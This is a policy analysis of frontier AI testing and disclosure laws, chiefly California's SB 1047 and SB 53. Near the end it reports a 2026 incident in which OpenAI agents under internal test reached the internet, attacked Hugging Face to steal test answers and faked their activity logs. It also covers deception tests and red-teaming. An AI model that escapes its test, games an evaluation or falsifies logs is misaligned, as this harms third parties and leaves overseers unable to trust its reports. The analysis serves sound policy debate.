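# Mandatory Pre-Deployment Testing and Disclosure Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

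## What testing, disclosure and release rules require

Governments have begun to write rules for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some rules require a developer to test a new model and report or publish the findings, but let the company decide whether to release it. Others prohibit release until somebody has judged the risk acceptable. California, New York and Illinois have laws of the first, lighter kind, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. These laws rely on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies on how they assess and reduce severe risks.

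### From training to release

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on very broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The word "could" matters because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They acknowledged that their definition was too loose for a statute and suggested computing power as a first way to identify frontier models.

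Lawmakers also use training compute to decide which models to cover. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law, listed in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill, uses the same computing threshold but sorts companies by spending as well as revenue. Its top tier covers developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

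Training a frontier model can take several months. A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers commonly save a copy partway through, called a checkpoint, which they can test while training continues. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by making it more likely to refuse risky instructions. The company's own staff and hired testers then use the model. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that his company had spent more than six months on this work for GPT-4 after training ended (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). A developer can release a model as a chatbot, as an interface on which other companies build products, or by publishing its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy.

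These stages overlap, and a rule that starts at release does not cover what happens earlier. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a company can use a model internally to create products or intellectual property without ever releasing it, and that thieves can take a model before its release date. They cited LLaMa, which Meta offered in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

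SB 53 has separate rules for internal use and deployment. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. Internal use therefore doesn't trigger a public report on the model. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets in writing.

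After releasing a model, a developer may add features or let customers fine-tune it, and either change can alter the risk. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of an existing model, just as it does for a new model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification if it calls for a new risk assessment.

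### What a pre-deployment test measures

In pre-deployment testing, testers try to find out what harm a model could do and how well its safeguards would hold, before the public can use it. To test for harm, they name a behaviour they do not want, such as giving practical help to a novice who is trying to make a biological weapon, and try to draw it out of the model. They often do this by red-teaming, which means acting as a determined attacker. Altman gave the senators another example, a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

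Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could manage without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. SB 53 similarly excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that the public can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

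Testers of safeguards check whether the model reliably does what its developer intends, including whether it refuses harmful requests and whether a hostile user can get round the refusal. They may also check whether the model deceives its evaluators about what it can do, which is much harder to detect. According to the same paper, evaluation methods in 2023 were at an early stage and lacked common standards.

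A test result still has to lead to a decision, and Anderljung and colleagues offered an example of how it might:

- A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions could go out with no special restrictions.
- An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person, but produces no new insights, could go out under careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months, because later improvements might make it more dangerous.
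- An assistant that helps to design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning.
- An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should stay unreleased, and its developer should consider deleting it.

Developers run most of these tests on their own models, at least at first, but they can also hire outside specialists. Anderljung and colleagues wanted those specialists to have expertise, enough time, and access close to an ordinary user's, and warned that a shallow review gives false assurance. Governments can also test models. Roll Call reported that President Donald Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies.

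Audits and risk-management assessments mainly examine a company's conduct, while a pre-deployment test examines one model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Government-licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, would assess how the very largest developers manage risk.

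### Five kinds of duty

Two laws can require the same test but differ entirely in what happens when a model does badly on it. The duties fall into five kinds, ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. **Publish information.** SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model that states, among other things, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.
2. **Test and report the results.** President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note.
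3. **Release only if the developer itself judges the risk acceptable.** SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.
4. **Release unless government issues a stop order.** Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
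5. **Release only after approval.** A company may sell a new drug in the United States only once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trials and agreed.

The following sections place each law, bill and order on this scale. Many fall at more than one point because legislators combine duties. For example, *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" but notes that it also contains an emergency power.

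Under SB 1047, the developer would judge for itself whether to release a model, and no official would have to see the tests first. The law would still constrain the developer by setting a standard, because the authorities could argue afterwards that the company had fallen short of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, valued New York's RAISE Act for this reason. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that this would give recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

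Stop orders and approval requirements both give government the final decision on whether a model is released. If the agency does nothing, the developer can release the model under a stop-order system but not under an approval requirement. An agency that is short of staff or expertise will therefore let models through under the first system and delay them under the second.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model or at the same time. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A company can publish the report at the moment it releases the model, which gives outsiders no time to object. Developers report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, after they happen. A developer has 15 days from discovery to file a report, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate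 authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties also come afterward, although the prospect of a fine may change what a company does beforehand.

A duty to test does not by itself keep dangerous models off the market. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regulator requiring tests before a company may go further, then using the data to decide whether it may. A law can require the tests without giving a regulator that decision. A developer can then get an alarming result, report it accurately and release the model the next day without breaking the duty to test.

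SB 53 sets no level of risk above which release is unlawful. It requires a large developer to explain how it defines its own thresholds and how it reviews its assessments when it decides whether to deploy. An analysis by the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". But a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so if it promises there not to release a model above a certain threshold, releasing one breaks the law. The developer can change that promise, as long as it publishes the materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

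### The licensing proposals of 2023

The argument between these approaches took shape at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, opened by arguing that companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Altman went further when asked what rules he would write, proposing a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw a licence. He also proposed specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits to confirm the results. He did not think the models of that time needed such a scheme. He intended it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, and he wanted smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects to be exempt.

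Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread release, with developers required to show why the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both Marcus and Altman. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and saw no need for a new agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded that some tools might need one. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took up a message similar to Altman's. It argued that licensing alone would not be enough.

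In July Anderljung and colleagues set out the idea more carefully. Their paper had 24 contributors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and some means of making companies comply, such as licensing. A licence to deploy would work much as drug approval does, and the developer would get it by showing that it met the standards. A licence to develop would apply earlier, with requirements such as protection against theft and a risk assessment before training, because a model can do harm before anyone releases it.

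They argued that government should have to approve the most dangerous models before release, because mistakes are hard to undo. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, others can copy a released model or reproduce what it does, and penalties come only after the harm. But they qualified this proposal heavily. They thought licences for the models of 2023 might be disproportionate to the risk, and they warned that hasty rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology or leave regulators dependent on the companies they oversee.

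In June 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would train models without a licence. To catch them, governments would have to watch data centres ever more closely as the cost of training fell. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and estimated that Falcon, then among the most capable open-source language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would delay the spread of a capability by a few years at most and would favour the leading companies. Their objection is stronger against lasting control over a given capability than against a review of each year's most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to build.

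Later that month Narayanan and Kapoor proposed an alternative in a post headed *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, arguing that the debate about harms was going on "in a data vacuum". In November, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), added that a new AI "super-regulator" could overlap and conflict with agencies that already had powers over AI. It preferred adverse-event reporting and outside audits under government oversight. The main argument for disclosure is that governments know too little to decide which models should pass. Reports and audits would give them that knowledge and let them check companies' claims, without the large staff that an approval system needs.

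Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

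## California's SB 1047, the vetoed bill that would have barred unsafe releases

In 2024, California came close to making it illegal to release some frontier models. SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, began moving through the Legislature in February, according to Tech Policy Press. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

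### Which models and which harms

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. The leading models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to an analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), so Wiener was writing rules for models that did not yet exist. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would have updated the number of operations every year, but it would have had no power to lower the cost threshold.

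The duties all concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person, and other harms of comparable severity.

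Early drafts counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, much like the test that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. The Assembly committee thought this too generous, since the maker of a robot that stabbed people could argue that a person might just as easily have used a knife. The final bill instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained why the word "ordinary" mattered in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. If a model combined obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon, the harm would still count, even though an expert could have found the papers.

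### Before training

Under the bill, several of a developer's duties began before it trained the model. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded and sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

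The bill also required the developer to have a written safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure and explain how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, access to new tools or the removal of safeguards. It also had to describe when the developer would order a shutdown. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

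The bill would have required the company to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. The state's Attorney General could have asked for the full version. The company would also have had to review the protocol every year, and senior staff would have had to make sure employees followed it.

### Before use or release

The next duties applied before the developer released the model, and also before it used the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that wanted a new model to write its own software would have had to meet them even if it never planned to sell access. It had to:

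- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests;
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, back to it.

The bill would also have barred developers from using or releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". This included internal use, with the same exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

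Under the bill, the developer would have made the first judgement about whether a risk was unreasonable, with no official review beforehand. Suppose a company found that its model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, but that its filters stopped nearly all such requests. It could decide that the remaining risk was reasonable and release the model that day. It would then have up to 30 days to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, assessing the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. If the Attorney General disagreed with the company's decision, the next step would be a lawsuit, and a court would make the final decision.

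Other checks continued after release. From 2026 the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to examine its compliance, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor could record violations and recommend changes, but could not take a model off the market. The developer also had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a serious failure of its controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The bill protected employees who reported violations to the authorities, or who reported an unreasonable risk from a model too small for the bill's other duties.

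### How the bill changed

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) examined a version of the bill that would have created the Frontier Model Division, a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. Developers would have filed their certifications with the division under penalty of perjury.

Early versions also let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a company cannot test a model until it has trained it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed and removed the exemption in June. It also replaced the requirement that developers "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition, because "refrain"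 arguably meant only that they should try their best not to. It added a requirement that, from 2028, developers obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The version that reached Newsom dropped the certificate but kept the annual audits.

The largest changes came in August, when amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges. The Government Operations Agency would have taken over three of the division's tasks: updating the computing threshold, writing rules for auditors and issuing safety guidance. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's regulations and guidance, but neither body could have approved or rejected a model. Developers would no longer have had to specify their tests before training because, Calvin explained, testing proceeds by trial and error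 and a company might not know in advance which tests it would need. The final bill instead required companies to record the specific tests before deployment.

Legislators also narrowed, but did not remove, the Attorney General's power to act before anyone was hurt. Under the July version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the Attorney General could seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, whether or not it had caused harm. The final bill allowed such fines against developers only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* overstated this change when it reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

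The final bill's wording on injunctions was broader in one respect. The July version would have allowed a court to order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. The final bill listed injunctions as a remedy without that condition, though it no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion. Calvin argued that ordinary California law would limit injunctions anyway, since the state's courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic (2024), the AI company that had proposed many of the amendments, wrote to Newsom that it still saw a risk of overreach because the Attorney General could use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred.

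### The argument over "unreasonable risk"

The bill did not define an unreasonable risk or set a probability above which a release became unlawful. A company spending more than $100 million on a model could not be sure that a court would later agree with its view of the tests. According to ThePrint, OpenAI complained that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. Anthropic had a narrower concern, that auditors would have to judge compliance with phrases such as "reasonable care" without settled standards.

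Supporters answered that courts apply such phrases all the time. The August amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care", which Calvin called the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Courts applying that standard consider what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Under the bill, they would have looked at the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks.

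Anthropic also argued for leaving the standard open because methods for reducing AI risk were closer to research problems than to established practice, so detailed rules would soon be out of date. It thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, once the industry knew more about what worked.

This defence is persuasive for the duties of care but weaker for the release ban. The ban applied if an unreasonable risk existed, whatever the developer believed, and did not mention care. A company that had tested thoroughly and missed a dangerous capability could have argued that no reasonable developer would have found it, but the text left a court to decide whether that excused the release. Comparing companies with one another would also have helped little if they all tested badly.

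### Supporters and opponents

Wiener's main argument was that California should not "wait for something bad to happen," as he told TechCrunch in a remark that Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* repeated. Fortune (2024) reported that he called the bill "light-touch" because it wrote into law the safety commitments that many large companies had already made. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill.

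Anthropic, which would have had to obey the bill, made part of the case for turning those commitments into law. It pointed out that some developers had no safety framework, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its framework or test results. It expected the bill to correct this at little cost. It also valued the link between liability and the quality of a company's protocol, because under a law that required only publication, a company could announce very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Anthropic endorsed the bill cautiously, telling Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that it was not certain.

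Opponents objected to holding a developer responsible for what other people did with its model. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. The final bill only partly met this objection. A developer would not have been responsible if a criminal could have done the same damage just as easily without its model, but it could have been if the model had materially helped. Anthropic defended this result, arguing that precautions by developers can greatly reduce misuse by others.

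A second group of critics thought California was the wrong government to act, or was acting too soon. OpenAI wanted federal regulation. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and warned that they would duplicate federal work. Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener observed that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill.

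The August amendments did not satisfy all of Wiener's fellow Democrats. In a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors had to be clear and enforceable. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and added that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

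Newsom first objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. The Assembly committee had foreseen part of this problem in June, when it noted that the Legislature might have to change the cost threshold if dangerous models became cheaper to train. Newsom was right about the gap, but it was a reason to cover more models rather than to veto the rules for the largest.

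He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them. That objection suits rules on hiring software or medical devices better than SB 1047. Developers of general-purpose models don't know every setting in which people will use them, and a model that can help make a weapon can do so in an ordinary chat window.

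Newsom also objected that the bill was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks, and to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He did not discuss the release ban or the meaning of "unreasonable risk", which had divided lawyers and companies for months.

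In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the governor's criticisms contradicted one another, faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked evidence "patently absurd" and wished Newsom's office had raised its concerns while there was still time to amend the text. He warned that without the bill, the companies faced only their own voluntary commitments, which nobody could enforce.

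On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later, California enacted SB 53, which contains no release ban.

### Where the bill falls on the scale

SB 1047 ranks third on the scale of duties because it would have banned unsafe releases but left the decision to the developer. It also included the two weaker duties, to publish and to report. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi says transparency was the main thing the bill would have added to existing law. An injunction could have worked like a stop order, but the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge to grant one. The final bill had no approval requirement. The June draft had one, which from 2028 would have barred developers from releasing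 a model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor.

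## California's SB 53, the first disclosure law for frontier developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. Large developers must also keep the promises they publish. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, several states had considered bills on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but SB 53 was the first to become law.

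### From the veto to the new law

The experts whom Newsom enlisted when he vetoed SB 1047 published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025 and described their approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of how California should put SB 53 into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have much of the technical expertise, and government bodies check what the companies say about those precautions.

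Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In July he added transparency duties for the largest AI companies, based on the experts' recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

Legislators then narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes, which included:

- dropping the independent audits that would have begun in 2030;
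- limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- replacing public disclosure of risks from internal use with confidential summaries;
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- allowing false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith;
- taking away the Attorney General's power to adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covers.

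Without audits, the bill relied much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

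SB 53 also lacks several other parts of SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down completely, or to have a safety protocol in place before training starts.

### What developers must publish and report

A large developer's safety framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, according to the text of the law in AGORA's archive. These include the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

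The law does not specify which safeguards are adequate. The Assembly committee read it as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never hired outside assessors could comply by saying so.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test. A large developer must summarise in its transparency report the risk assessments that its own framework calls for. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow the framework. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports.

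Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The public sees much less about internal use, because the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries it receives to staff who need to know. The state's public records law does not apply to the summaries, or to the incident reports that developers file with the same office. Anyone may report an incident, but developers must report only four kinds:

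- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

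### Making companies keep their promises

Large developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before 2026. SB 53 makes the promises in these frameworks binding, even though no legislator or official chose them.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that it will not release a model able to break into a well-defended network without human help unless it also has a system that detects and blocks such attacks. Tests show that a new model has this ability. The blocking system is not ready, but the company releases the model on 1 March.

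The Attorney General could sue the company for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, without having to show that anyone was harmed. The company's transparency report, due by 1 March, must cover the test results and the steps taken to follow the framework, so the company would have to reveal the missing safeguard, leave out required information or mislead readers. A materially false claim that it had followed the framework would be a separate violation, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

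But SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the release or recall the model. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a company could not, even if the model later attacked its network. If the developer had never promised a blocking system in its framework, releasing the same model without one would not have violated SB 53.

The company could also drop the promised blocking system from its framework on 28 February, release the model the next day and publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification. The text doesn't settle whether the old framework still binds the company until the new one is published, and the Attorney General could argue that it does. A change on 2 March would come too late, because the company would already have broken its promise.

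This arrangement rewards vague promises. The Attorney General can check whether a company kept to a precise threshold and safeguard, but has almost nothing to check if the company promised only "appropriate" measures. The duty to describe thresholds reduces this problem only slightly, because the company chooses how precisely to describe them.

In February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it believed it was complying with the law, as Fortune (2026) reported. They disagreed partly about what OpenAI's framework meant. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, thought OpenAI was calling its own criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan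 nor updated it before the release. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a post on a small website, quoted his remark.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Whatever the merits of the complaint, OpenAI both wrote the rule and interpreted it first. A court could overrule a company's reading of its own framework only if the Attorney General brought a case.

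### Finding out about violations

The Attorney General also has to find out that a company has broken a promise. ARI pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and its own suspicions. Some violations would be visible in a transparency report, but others, such as skipping an internal review that the company's framework requires, might be known only to a few employees.

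SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

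However, covered employees include only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee's analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from the definition, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary says they are protected. The definition also excludes an engineer outside the safety team who happens to see alarming test results. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late changes.

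California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, so "illusion" is too strong. The gap is in protection for reporting dangers that break no law. The general law can help the engineer report that the company ignored its framework, but the engineer may have no protection if the framework never dealt with the danger, which is when the state most needs the tip.

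### The case for starting with transparency

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* found that SB 53 fully met none of ten principles for governing AI. It rated the law "partial" on security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" on five principles including safety and accountability, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability. It concluded that addressing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles because of its release ban, audits and regulatory board.

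Some of those low scores have little to do with catastrophic risk. Data stewardship, for example, includes intellectual property rights in training data, which SB 53 was never meant to address. "Disclosure of intentions" also understates the law, which requires large developers to summarise their test results and follow their own frameworks. But the objection about verification is sound, because companies report their own findings and no independent auditor has to confirm them.

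Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a first step that will produce the evidence governments lack. They argue that acting too early could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. Brookings similarly described disclosure as a way to build the "information infrastructure" for later AI policy. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 was not based on evidence, so this argument also addressed a reason for vetoing it.

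Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do not think SB 53 is sufficient. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Some of the contributors have since joined the institutions they wrote about: one writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

If SB 53 is mainly meant to produce evidence, it should be judged by what the state learns from it. Much of that evidence will stay private or arrive late. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to summarise the incidents it has reviewed until January 2027, and its summary will be anonymised. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time.

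### The first year

Nobody outside the state government can yet say how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. There is also no official count of frameworks, because companies publish them on their own websites and do not have to file them with the state. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

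The hearing was about a cyberattack in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research group METR, reported that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they faked parts of their activity logs. According to KQED, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

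Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack clearly falls outside most of the law's definitions, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic.

The definition that covers deception is harder to rule out. Agents that fake their logs are arguably deceiving their developer, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. The state would still have had to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

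The Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for ordinary data breaches, but a law built on learning from incidents should require a report when hundreds of agents escape a test and attack another company. The public learned about the attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators whom OpenAI chose to let in. Those investigators could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

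Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill treated serious failures of a developer's controls as reportable if they increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Its ban on unsafe use would have helped less because it exempted training and evaluation.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's office said that the law was designed to be updated as threats changed. The law's update process is narrow, however. Each year the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to redefine "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but it is not required to review the definition of "critical safety incident."

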